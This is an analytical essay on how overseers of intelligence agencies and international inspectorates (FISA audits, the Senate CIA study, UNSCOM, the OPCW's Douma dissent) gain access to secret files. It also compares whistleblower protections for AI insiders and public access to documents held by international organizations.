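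The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, settled much of the argument in December 2019. His staff had examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2020). He found that the FBI had enough reason to open its wider investigation of the campaign's links with Russia and that political bias had not influenced the decision, but he also found 17 "significant errors or omissions" in the four applications (Washington Examiner, *DOJ inspector general finds 17 'significant errors or omissions'*). For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been giving the CIA information about his Russian contacts. An FBI lawyer had altered an email in a way that concealed this, and later pleaded guilty.

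Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual by auditing 29 other applications to spy on Americans. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained errors or facts without adequate support (Setzer 2020, *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications*).

The Justice Department later told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, only four of them material. That makes the errors much less alarming, although the department was judging its own work. The audit is still better evidence about ordinary practice than the Page review is, because Horowitz went looking without waiting for a complaint, and the people in those 29 files did not know they had anything to complain about.

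### The Senate and the CIA's prisoners

The CIA began holding and brutally interrogating terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002. At first it told only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. It briefed the other members on 6 September 2006, a few hours before President George W. Bush announced the programme on television and ten months after The Washington Post revealed the prisons.

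In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee opened a full study after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages, which the committee approved in December 2012. Two years later the committee published 525 pages of findings and summary. The staff found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, of whom at least 26 did not meet its own standard for detention. They also found that the CIA's internal cables often contradicted what it had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about the value of harsh interrogation.

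The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the conclusion that harsh methods had produced no unique intelligence. They also complained that the staff had not interviewed CIA officers, many of whom were under criminal investigation during part of the study. The complaint about interviews is fair, because the study had to explain why officials acted as they did, but it does less to weaken the findings about what they wrote at the time.

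The CIA had insisted that the staff work in a CIA building on CIA computers, but had agreed not to look at the committee's part of the network. On those computers, the staff found an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's files to learn how the staff had got it. The agency's inspector general found that five employees had gained access improperly, and the director, John Brennan, apologised. A panel that Brennan appointed recommended that nobody be punished.

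The study is the best example of cleared overseers exposing wrongdoing in detail, but it came too late to stop any of it, because President Barack Obama had closed the prisons in 2009. More than 6,000 pages stayed classified. The study's main practical effect came in 2015, when Congress restricted all government interrogators to methods in a published Army manual.

Britain's committee investigated British agencies' part in the abuse both before and after Parliament strengthened its powers. In 2005 and 2007 it relied heavily on what the agencies chose to tell it, and it found few incidents and no complicity in secret transfers of prisoners. After the Justice and Security Act 2013 gave it the power to require documents, its staff examined about 40,000. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British officers continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or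 suspected mistreatment.

The two results differ partly because former prisoners' lawsuits and another inquiry had brought out more evidence by then. But much of the difference came from access to the files. The prime minister, Theresa May, still refused to let the committee question the officers who had been on the ground, so the committee ended its inquiry early.

### The tribunal and the hidden rules

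Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, received messages that the Americans had intercepted. In July 2013 the parliamentary committee looked into this and declared that GCHQ had not broken the law. Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

The government would neither confirm nor deny most of the facts, so the two sides argued in open court about whether the alleged conduct would be lawful if it had happened. The tribunal then held a closed hearing, without the campaigners, where it saw the agencies' internal rules for requesting American data and persuaded the government to publish a short description of them. In December 2014 it ruled that the arrangement was lawful now that the public knew roughly what the rules were. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangement had been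 unlawful before the description was published, because people have a right to know in outline when the state may read their messages.

Parliament had created the tribunal 15 years earlier, and this was its first ruling against an intelligence agency. GCHQ did not have to stop anything, and the campaigners thought a few paragraphs of summary were a poor substitute for the rules. Yet the ruling established that British agencies cannot keep such rules entirely secret, which is what opponents of secret law want most. Neither the committee nor the tribunal would have considered the question that year without the leak.

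### Secrets that belong to another country

Overseers are weakest when agencies cooperate across borders. Under originator control, an agency that receives secret information from abroad may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. Agencies obey this rule because nobody shares secrets with a partner who reveals them, which is the reason Amano gave the senators about Parchin. If Danish officers act on an American tip, Denmark's overseers may need American permission to read it, while American overseers can read it but have no authority over what the Danes did next.

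Both parts of this system failed the Canadian engineer Maher Arar. In 2002 American officials detained him as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A Canadian judge, Dennis O'Connor, led an inquiry with access to Canada's secret files and cleared him in 2006. O'Connor found that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about Arar without the usual restrictions on its use, so originator control might have protected him if the police had applied it. But O'Connor could not examine the decision to send Arar to Syria, because the American government declined to give evidence.

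British judges tested the rule in 2010, when the Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs about the CIA's treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident, despite the foreign secretary's warning that the Americans might share less intelligence. They did so partly because an American court had already made the main facts public. Ministers later said that the Americans had grown more cautious, but published no evidence of this. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then barred courts from ordering disclosure of that kind. The Act also strengthened the parliamentary committee, but it lets ministers withhold material from the committee if the foreign government that supplied it does not consent.

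In Denmark, a whistleblower gave the expert oversight board material about the military intelligence service in 2019. The next year the board announced that the service had withheld crucial information from it and given it false answers since 2014, and the government suspended the service's head. Danish journalists then reported that the service had helped the US National Security Agency tap cables, and that the agency had used them to spy on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. A commission of judges cleared the service in December 2021 but published almost none of its reasons. The Danish public therefore has two conflicting official findings, both based on secret files, and no way to judge between them. Germany, whose leaders were the targets, had no overseer who could question the Danish service.

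The government that sent the tip in the data-centre case could apply the same rule. Judges from the host country might then have clearance to see every file in the inspectorate and still need that government's permission to read the document that started the inspection.

### Weakening the overseers

Governments can also disable an oversight body by removing its members or leaving it short of staff. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Because one seat was already empty, the dismissals left the board with one member and no quorum, according to FIPA's *Federal judge blocks Trump’s firing of two Democratic members*.

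Two of the three sued, and the case came to Judge Walton, who had rebuked the National Security Agency in 2009. In May 2025 he ruled the dismissals illegal, because unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) let the dismissals stand while it considered the case. In October it postponed the hearing until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire members of another agency (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

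The loss also matters outside the United States. One of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc, told Just Security that the European Union had relied heavily on the board's independent reports when it accepted that American companies could protect Europeans' data.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has kept its members but lost much of its staff. It had long been allowed 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year, but the Cabinet Office cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million for 2024–25, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2025). Meanwhile, the organizations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and money, although the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee said that it had at times been unable to perform its legal duties. In July 2025 it met a prime minister for the first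 time in over ten years, and it then received approval to hire more people.

That meeting took place the day before the public learned of a secret the committee should have known about. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence had sent out a spreadsheet containing hidden details of more than 18,500 applications from Afghans seeking refuge in Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when somebody posted part of the file on Facebook. From September a court order called a superinjunction forbade anyone to report the leak or the order's existence.

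AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) describes how ministers, under the secrecy order, built a relocation scheme that grew from about 200 principal applicants in December 2023 to about 3,000 by October 2024, or 24,000 people including their families. It adds that government auditors did not trust the ministry's cost estimate of £850 million. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, later heard that the government was considering a new parliamentary committee to oversee the most sensitive defence work, and complained that progress was far too slow.

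The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) demanded the intelligence assessments as soon as the order ended. It also asked why government lawyers had told the Court of Appeal that the committee could not see the material, since the 2013 Act does not allow officials to withhold information from the committee merely because it is classified or sensitive. The committee's members already read highly classified papers and are bound by the Official Secrets Act, so the need to hide the leak from the Taliban did not justify hiding it from the committee.

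The judges did hear opposing arguments in this case, because several newspapers knew about the leak and their lawyers fought the order behind closed doors. In May 2024 a High Court judge ruled that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal restored it a month later. A review by Paul Rimmer, a retired official, changed the outcome. He concluded in 2025 that the spreadsheet was unlikely to add much to the danger the Afghans already faced. The Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) accepts that a short period of secrecy may have been justified but argues that such a reassessment should have happened much sooner. It calls for published rules on when governments may seek such orders and when they must tell Parliament.

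An official report confirmed in July 2026 that MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had given courts false evidence about a neo-Nazi informant, and the government promised tighter oversight (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). The judges had believed MI5 until the BBC produced a recording that contradicted its evidence.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee gained one useful role in 2026. The House of Commons had demanded government papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Ministers wanted to redact passages on security grounds, and the committee now decides whether they may. It considered its first redaction on 5 March and approved it (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). In November the head of the Cabinet Office, Catherine Little, confirmed in a letter to the committee's chairman that any further papers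 needing redactions would go through the same process (Little, 2026).

### What successful overseers had

| Case | Who exposed it first | What cleared overseers had done before | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | A leaker | The court approved it; the committees knew | The privacy board |
| Page applications | Committee Republicans, in a disputed memo | The court approved all four | The inspector general |
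| CIA prisons | Reporters | The CIA had briefed only a few | Senate committee staff |
| British role in prisoner abuse | Reporters and former prisoners | The committee found little | The same committee, with more access |
| British use of American data | A leaker | The committee found nothing illegal | The tribunal |
| Danish military intelligence | A whistleblower | The board received false answers | Still disputed |
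| Afghan data breach | A Facebook post | The committee did not know | Rimmer and the Defence Committee |

The table's second column supports Sagar's argument, but a list of known scandals is bound to do so. The table is more useful for comparing overseers with each other.

Direct access to files made the clearest difference. Horowitz, the Senate staff and the British committee in 2018 could compare officials' claims with what those officials had written to each other. The surveillance court and the British committee in 2007 mostly had to rely on officials' claims. Rimmer had limited powers, but he could read the assessments and question the people who wrote them.

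An overseer needs its own staff to read a million documents. The CIA's search would have been much harder if the Senate staff had used the Senate's own computers. The Cabinet Office could weaken Britain's committee without refusing it any documents, because the committee's nine staff could not have read very many.

Adversarial argument helps most with questions of law. Open argument exposed the weakness of the legal interpretation that allowed the collection of phone records, which judges of the secret court had accepted for seven years. Adversarial argument helps less when the dispute is about facts that only the government knows. In the Afghan case, for example, the newspapers' lawyers could not commission their own assessment of the Taliban's intentions.

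Without the power to publish, an overseer who finds something can do little about it. Wyden knew about the phone records from his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he could only hint at them in public. The privacy board could not issue orders, but it could publish a 238-page report explaining its reasons to Congress. Even a committee with the right to publish may have to bargain over the text with the agency it is criticising. The Senate committee spent most of 2014 arguing with the CIA and the White House about what to black out in the summary of its interrogation report, which appeared nearly six years after the programme ended.

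## What leaks and dissent inside inspectorates have achieved: UNSCOM and the OPCW

International inspectors who think their organization has gone wrong have few places to complain. They answer to no parliament, national courts usually cannot hear their case, and they have promised not to talk to reporters. In two inspectorates, the complaints became public anyway. Leaks about UNSCOM, the UN's inspectorate in Iraq, were largely true and revealed that the United States had used its inspectors as cover for spying. At the OPCW, two inspectors accused their managers of hiding evidence about a chemical attack in Syria. Their complaint about how the organization treated them was fair, but later evidence has mostly contradicted their doubts about the attack.

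### How the inspectors in Iraq came to depend on spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no satellites or informants of its own. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), more than 40 countries helped it, often by lending experts who stayed on their home governments' payrolls. The United States also flew spy planes over Iraq for it. According to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence such as satellite photographs and defectors' tips, and they were running out of leads.

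Vest and Madsen (1999) reported that France and Russia, which were helping UNSCOM but also hoped to do business with Iraq, used inspectors as spies.

The inspectors' work also drew them close to ordinary espionage. Iraq used the units that protected its president, Saddam Hussein, to hide weapons and documents, so the inspectors wanted to know what those units were saying. But a radio message about moving a crate of missile parts might also reveal where Saddam was sleeping, and a government that wanted to overthrow him would be more interested in his location than in the missile parts.

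In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial receivers into Iraq, recorded the security units' coded radio traffic and had the recordings delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) described this arrangement from American and UN officials' accounts. In 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping, which let American officials decide how much to pass back to the inspectors.

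### The reports of 1998 and 1999

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer, led UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq hid its weapons. He resigned in August 1998 and accused the Clinton administration of undermining the inspections. He objected then to American restraint, saying Washington kept holding back confrontational visits to suspect sites. The spying allegations came later. In February 1999 The New York Times reported that Ritter's forthcoming book described CIA operatives on the inspection teams, according to CBS News.

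On 6 January, The Boston Globe and The Washington Post had already reported that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. The Post cited people close to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, who said he had convincing evidence of this. Annan's spokesman rejected their description of his views in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, denied the allegation outright: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

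The same day, American officials admitted that they had received information from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Two days later the Post reported that the United States had used equipment that inspectors had installed to listen to his security forces, on and off, for nearly three years.

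In March the Post described a separate operation. UNSCOM relayed pictures from cameras in Iraqi factories to Baghdad. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed the relay system in 1996 hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes the Post as reporting that they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge.

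This makes Butler's denial easier to understand, though not altogether convincing. He could regard the radio intercepts as part of the search for weapons, and nobody had told UNSCOM about the antennas. He could vouch for his own orders, but his denial also covered what American technicians had put inside the boxes, which he had no means of checking. Outsiders also had no way to check the assurance of an American spokesman, David Leavy, that nobody had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change Iraq's government.

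### What followed in Iraq

The inspectors had already left Iraq when the leaks appeared, so the leaks did not drive them out. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections, and he withdrew his staff just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The targets included offices and barracks of the security organizations whose communications UNSCOM had helped to intercept. The Americans had other sources, so the overlap does not prove that they used the intercepts to choose targets, but Iraq probably assumed that they had.

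Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and American officials had now confirmed part of this. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

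The leaks deserve some of the credit for these improvements. But Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when it faced invasion. Four months later the United States and its allies invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist. Inspections during the four-year gap might have made that mistake harder to make, though the bombing probably did more than the newspaper reports to keep inspectors out.

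The public also forgot much of what it had learned. FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, found that one newspaper repeatedly misreported the 1998 withdrawal, although its own reporters had described it correctly at the time. In 2002 The Boston Globe, which had helped break the spying story, described the spying as an Iraqi accusation.

### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed more than 40 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, whose job was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who.

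The mission published an interim report in July 2018 and a 106-page final one on 1 March 2019. DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) reported that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The mission had found two yellow gas cylinders, one on a balcony and the other on a bed beneath a hole in a roof. It said it could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical without autopsies.

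In May 2019 a group of British academics who doubted that the Syrian government had carried out the Douma attack published a leaked 15-page OPCW engineering assessment. In it Ian Henderson, an inspector who had helped the mission in Syria, concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. This implied that rebels had staged the scene, since only the government had aircraft there. The OPCW replied that the mission's task did not include determining who was responsible, and told Henderson to give his work to a new team with the power to assign blame.

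Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft, made a different complaint. In June 2018 he and two colleagues had consulted German military toxicologists, who said that the victims' rapid foaming at the mouth and apparent sudden collapse did not fit chlorine. The final report omitted both the meeting and this opinion. Whelan (2026) adds that it also left out that the levels of certain chlorinated chemicals were no higher than one would expect in nature. He says he was protesting against bias in the investigation and did not claim to know whether there had been a chemical attack.

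In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", put his case to an invited panel in Brussels. One panellist was José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, who was dismissed in 2002 at American insistence. A tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. WikiLeaks then published internal emails and drafts, including Whelan's June 2018 protest against a rewritten interim report that he believed misrepresented the evidence. The documents confirm a dispute, but Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argues that they also cast doubt on the claim that managers systematically ignored their staff. Al-Bab is the website of Brian Whitaker, a British journalist and persistent critic of those who deny Syrian chemical attacks.

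### The confidentiality inquiry and the tribunal

The director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leak. His deputy ran it, with investigators hired from outside, and they interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's resulting *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

The inquiry found that Henderson had asked university professors for help after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained files with the OPCW's highest confidentiality marking. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Whelan kept discussing confidential material with staff after he left in August 2018. The inquiry called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but could not establish who had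 given the assessment to the website. Neither man cooperated. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020), which takes the inspectors' side, accused the inquiry of going to great lengths to discredit them.

The inquiry examined who had seen which files, but not whether the final report should have mentioned the toxicologists. On the merits, Arias said the two men had "manifestly incomplete information" because the team had done most of its analysis after they stopped working on the investigation. He called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

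Whelan had tried to raise his concerns inside the organization first, as Sagar would require of a leaker. In March and April 2019 he wrote to Arias and offered to fly to the Netherlands to meet him. The answer came in June, and Whelan says it addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. That August, after he emailed two former colleagues, Arias's chief of staff told them that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan was later barred for life from working for the OPCW.

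He challenged the sanction at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. In late 2025 the judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process, told it to withdraw its decision and awarded him €20,000. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), he had asked for €350,000, and the case concerned disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma.

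The lawsuit did bring out facts that the OPCW had not previously confirmed. The OPCW's lawyers argued that Whelan's letters to Arias were improper because they contained "Highly Protected" information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, treats this as an admission of a cover-up. The lawyers' statement confirms the omission but doesn't show a dishonest motive. It also suggests that a former inspector could get into trouble for telling the head of the inspectorate what its own experts had said.

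### Were the dissenters right about the attack?

The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders in Douma, killing 43 people the team could name. The team had studied 70 samples, 66 witness interviews, satellite images and munitions tests, according to CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. It had also investigated claims that rebels staged the attack and found nothing concrete to support them.

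The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which international fact-finding bodies commonly use. It requires enough reliable evidence to persuade a reasonable person, but less than a criminal court needs to convict. The OPCW (2023) stated that the team was not a judicial body and could not assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final ruling that Syria had broken the treaty.

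This is much better evidence about the cylinders than Henderson's assessment. The mission consulted independent specialists in mechanics, ballistics and metallurgy before its final report, and the new team did further tests. The medical question is less settled. A toxicologist whom the team did not name found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos of the dead. The new finding may well be right, but the OPCW has never publicly explained why it rejected the German opinion, and it would lose little by doing so.

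Further evidence may come from the more than 50,000 pages of documents that Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW since President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The organisation's staff are still reading them.

Partial leaks mislead most easily when nobody else can see the rest of the file, and Russia, Assad's ally, took advantage of the OPCW's silence in 2018. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. The report mentioned traces of a drug called BZ, and Lavrov suggested that BZ, not a Russian nerve agent, had poisoned Skripal. The OPCW then had to explain that it had put the BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories.

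### Silence after leaving, immunity and staff tribunals

Besides their secrecy agreements, OPCW staff have a duty of discretion that, like the one at the IAEA, continues after they leave. Other organizations have similar rules. The UN Dispute Tribunal (2023) describes a case in which a senior official told a UN employee that raising her complaints of misconduct with outsiders would breach her duties.

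An employee of an ordinary company could take such a dispute to a national court. International organizations, however, have legal immunity so that their host country cannot control them through its judges. This protects inspectors from a government that dislikes their findings, but it also blocks claims by an organization's own staff unless its head waives immunity. In a 2005 case before a Paris court, an OECD employee contested the secretary-general's refusal to do so. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that such immunity can be acceptable, partly because staff may have other reasonable ways to protect their rights.

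Staff of the OPCW and dozens of other organizations can take employment disputes to the ILO's tribunal, which can cancel decisions and award money. Its rulings are final. But the tribunal deals with employment law, so it could rule that the OPCW had disciplined Whelan unfairly without considering whether chlorine causes foaming at the mouth. Members of the public cannot bring cases. The process is also slow, since Whelan waited more than five years after the inquiry for a ruling.

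Employees often lose at the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT). In February 2025 it dismissed a claim by Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization official, that he had suffered retaliation for reporting misconduct. Several campaign groups protested the ruling in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*.

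### What an official channel could have changed

A recorded minority opinion would have helped most with the toxicology. If the mission had published two paragraphs explaining the German view and why the mission preferred another, the OPCW would have had much less to defend. Critics could still have disagreed, but they could not have said the mission suppressed the opinion.

Recording dissent achieves little if the public never sees it. In a secret American assessment in October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The version published that month left out this dissent and claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons.

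Somebody must also decide who has the right to dissent. Henderson was not a formal member of the mission. Whelan was, but the OPCW told the tribunal that he had handed over his files on 12 July 2018 and so was not entitled to see member states' later questions. Arias had previously written to him that he remained on the team until 3 August. Giving the right to everyone who had worked on a case would have avoided this dispute, although a hostile government might then try to place a dissenter on the staff.

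An outside scientific panel could have tested the dissenters' claims. The Brussels panel could not do this properly, because Whelan's supporters had chosen it and it heard only his side. Official forums were not much better. In March 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council voted down a proposal for the whole mission to brief it, according to the sceptics' *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*. Russia then convened an informal Security Council meeting in January 2020, where Henderson spoke by video. Russia's ambassador to the UN circulated the proceedings (Nebenzia, 2020). But a meeting run by Assad's main ally was a poor place to settle an engineering question. A better panel would have had a toxicologist, a ballistics expert and the complete file, and would have published its reasons without naming witnesses.

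Whelan objected to having to go through Arias's chief of staff, a former French envoy to the OPCW, because France had bombed Syria over Douma. An ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints, could have bypassed the chief of staff and got Whelan a reply by asking the mission for a written explanation. But an ombudsman usually cannot impose an answer, and could not have judged the chemistry.

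None of this would have helped UNSCOM much. Its leaders did not know about the hidden antennas, so an internal dissenter had nothing to report until an outsider talked. Even a complaint to the Security Council would have gone to a body where the United States has a veto. UNMOVIC's staffing and intelligence rules were a better remedy, but an AI inspectorate would have trouble copying them because it would probably need to borrow engineers from American and Chinese companies. Few others know how to examine the largest data centres.

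### Legal protection for AI insiders in 2026

National laws now protect some people who report dangers at AI companies. These laws differ most in whether they cover people other than employees and whether they ever allow an insider to go to the press.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January |
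| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | The company or public authorities; the public under certain conditions | Covers AI Act breaches since August |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal regulators, the Justice Department, Congress and managers | A bill in committee |

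California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A protected employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the person who made a report how they are responding to it. The narrow definition of a protected employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as a technician who sees strange network traffic.

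The EU directive goes further, allowing a person to publish if the authorities fail to act within about three months, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably be useless or bring retaliation. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who found the defence ministry's grid-hacking model in the data-centre case could therefore not rely on the Act, and the directive does not protect people who disclose classified information.

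The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, covers security lapses that could allow theft of AI technology, as well as dangers to public safety and national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also bar employment contracts from waiving these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups back the bill and that nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August.

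Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect outside evaluators whom a developer contracts to test its models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws such as California's. Evaluators are often the only outsiders who have examined a model before its release, and a developer that dislikes their warnings can hire someone else next time.

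Inspectors at an international AI organization would be even worse off. The organization's immunity would keep most of their claims out of national courts, whatever these laws said about private employers. Unless its founding treaty named people they could take their concerns to, such as board members or cleared legislators, they would be in Whelan's position, writing to a director who had told his staff not to answer.

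## Can the public obtain documents from international organizations?

More than a hundred countries have freedom-of-information laws that let people request government documents, but each law binds only that country's own authorities. An international organization answers requests under its own rules, if it has any. The World Bank and the European Union grant most requests at least in part, whereas the IAEA adopted a disclosure policy in 1996 and never published it.

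### Why national laws do not apply

The immunity that blocks most staff lawsuits against international organizations also protects their files. A 1946 convention makes all the UN's documents "inviolable", so no national authority may seize them or order the UN to produce them. The IAEA, the World Bank and most similar bodies have equivalent protection. Without it, an Austrian court could demand the IAEA's files on any country, because the agency is based in Vienna.

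This protection can apply even when criminal defendants seek the records. In 2016 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that no Canadian court could make the World Bank hand over its investigators' records to several people accused of conspiring to bribe officials in Bangladesh. The alleged bribes concerned a bridge that the Bank planned to help finance, and its investigators had passed tips to the police. A reporter therefore has little hope of getting such files through a court.

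Member governments hold copies of many of these documents, and citizens can request them. But British law, for example, exempts from disclosure confidential information that the government receives from an international organization.

Member governments also limit what an organization itself may release. In 2014 the historian Jacob Hamblin wrote in The Conversation that the IAEA considers itself obliged to withhold a document until every country mentioned in it agrees to its release. Hamblin thinks this makes the secrecy permanent in practice.

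### Four sets of rules

| | Starting point | Exceptions | Time to reply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Everything is open unless an exception applies | A list of ten | Target of 20 working days | The Bank's own committee, then outside experts |
| EU institutions | Everything is open unless an exception applies | Listed in law | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases | Internal review, then the courts or the Ombudsman |
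| UN Secretariat | Openness in principle, but no general right to request documents | Categories in its classification rules | None | None |
| IAEA, as of 2015 | Board documents stay restricted until somebody releases them | Unpublished | None | None |

Until 2010, the World Bank released only the documents on a set list. According to the World Bank's *Access to Information*, the public may now have any document that is not on a list of exceptions, so a document that nobody thought to list is open instead of secret.

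The World Bank closed 450 requests in the year to June 2022, 81 per cent of them within 20 working days, according to its *Access to Information Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022*. It handled 329 of the requests under its access to information policy and refused only seven outright. That figure slightly understates refusals, because the Bank separately counted another seven requests for information that came under other restrictions.

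People whose requests the World Bank refuses can appeal to a committee inside the Bank, which made 102 decisions between August 2010 and May 2026. They can then appeal to the Access to Information Appeals Board, a panel of outside experts that includes a former Scottish information commissioner. *Appeals Body Says World Bank Violated Access Policy* (McIntosh, 2014) describes an appeal by McIntosh's own website, FreedomInfo.org, which wanted to see the requests that other people had sent the Bank in October 2013. The board ordered the Bank to release them because it could easily have blacked out any exempt passages. The board also partly overruled the Bank in both cases it decided in the 2022 fiscal year, which concerned cyclone recovery in Mozambique and the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

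The experts have less power over the Bank's most senior decision-makers. According to the World Bank's *Appeals*, nobody can appeal a decision by its Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member governments. The experts also cannot review cases in which the Bank uses a special prerogative to withhold information it would normally release. In 2016 the Bank refused to release the transcript of a 1951 Board meeting about Iran, held while the Bank was trying to mediate a dispute over Iranian oil. *World Bank Denies Access to Document on Access Policy* (2017) reports that the Bank cited lawyers' confidentiality and the need to protect its deliberations. Protecting candid discussion is a weak reason to withhold a transcript after 65 years.

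The EU goes further by giving people a right to documents that they can enforce in court. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) lets any EU citizen or resident request documents without giving a reason. If the institution refuses or does not reply, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then sue or complain to the Ombudsman, who investigates the institutions.

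EU institutions must refuse to release a document if doing so would harm defence, public security, international relations, economic policy or a person's privacy. They must also protect commercial interests, legal advice, inspections and internal deliberations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Most exceptions last no more than 30 years. Member states can object to the release of ordinary documents they supplied, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* notes that they have no veto.

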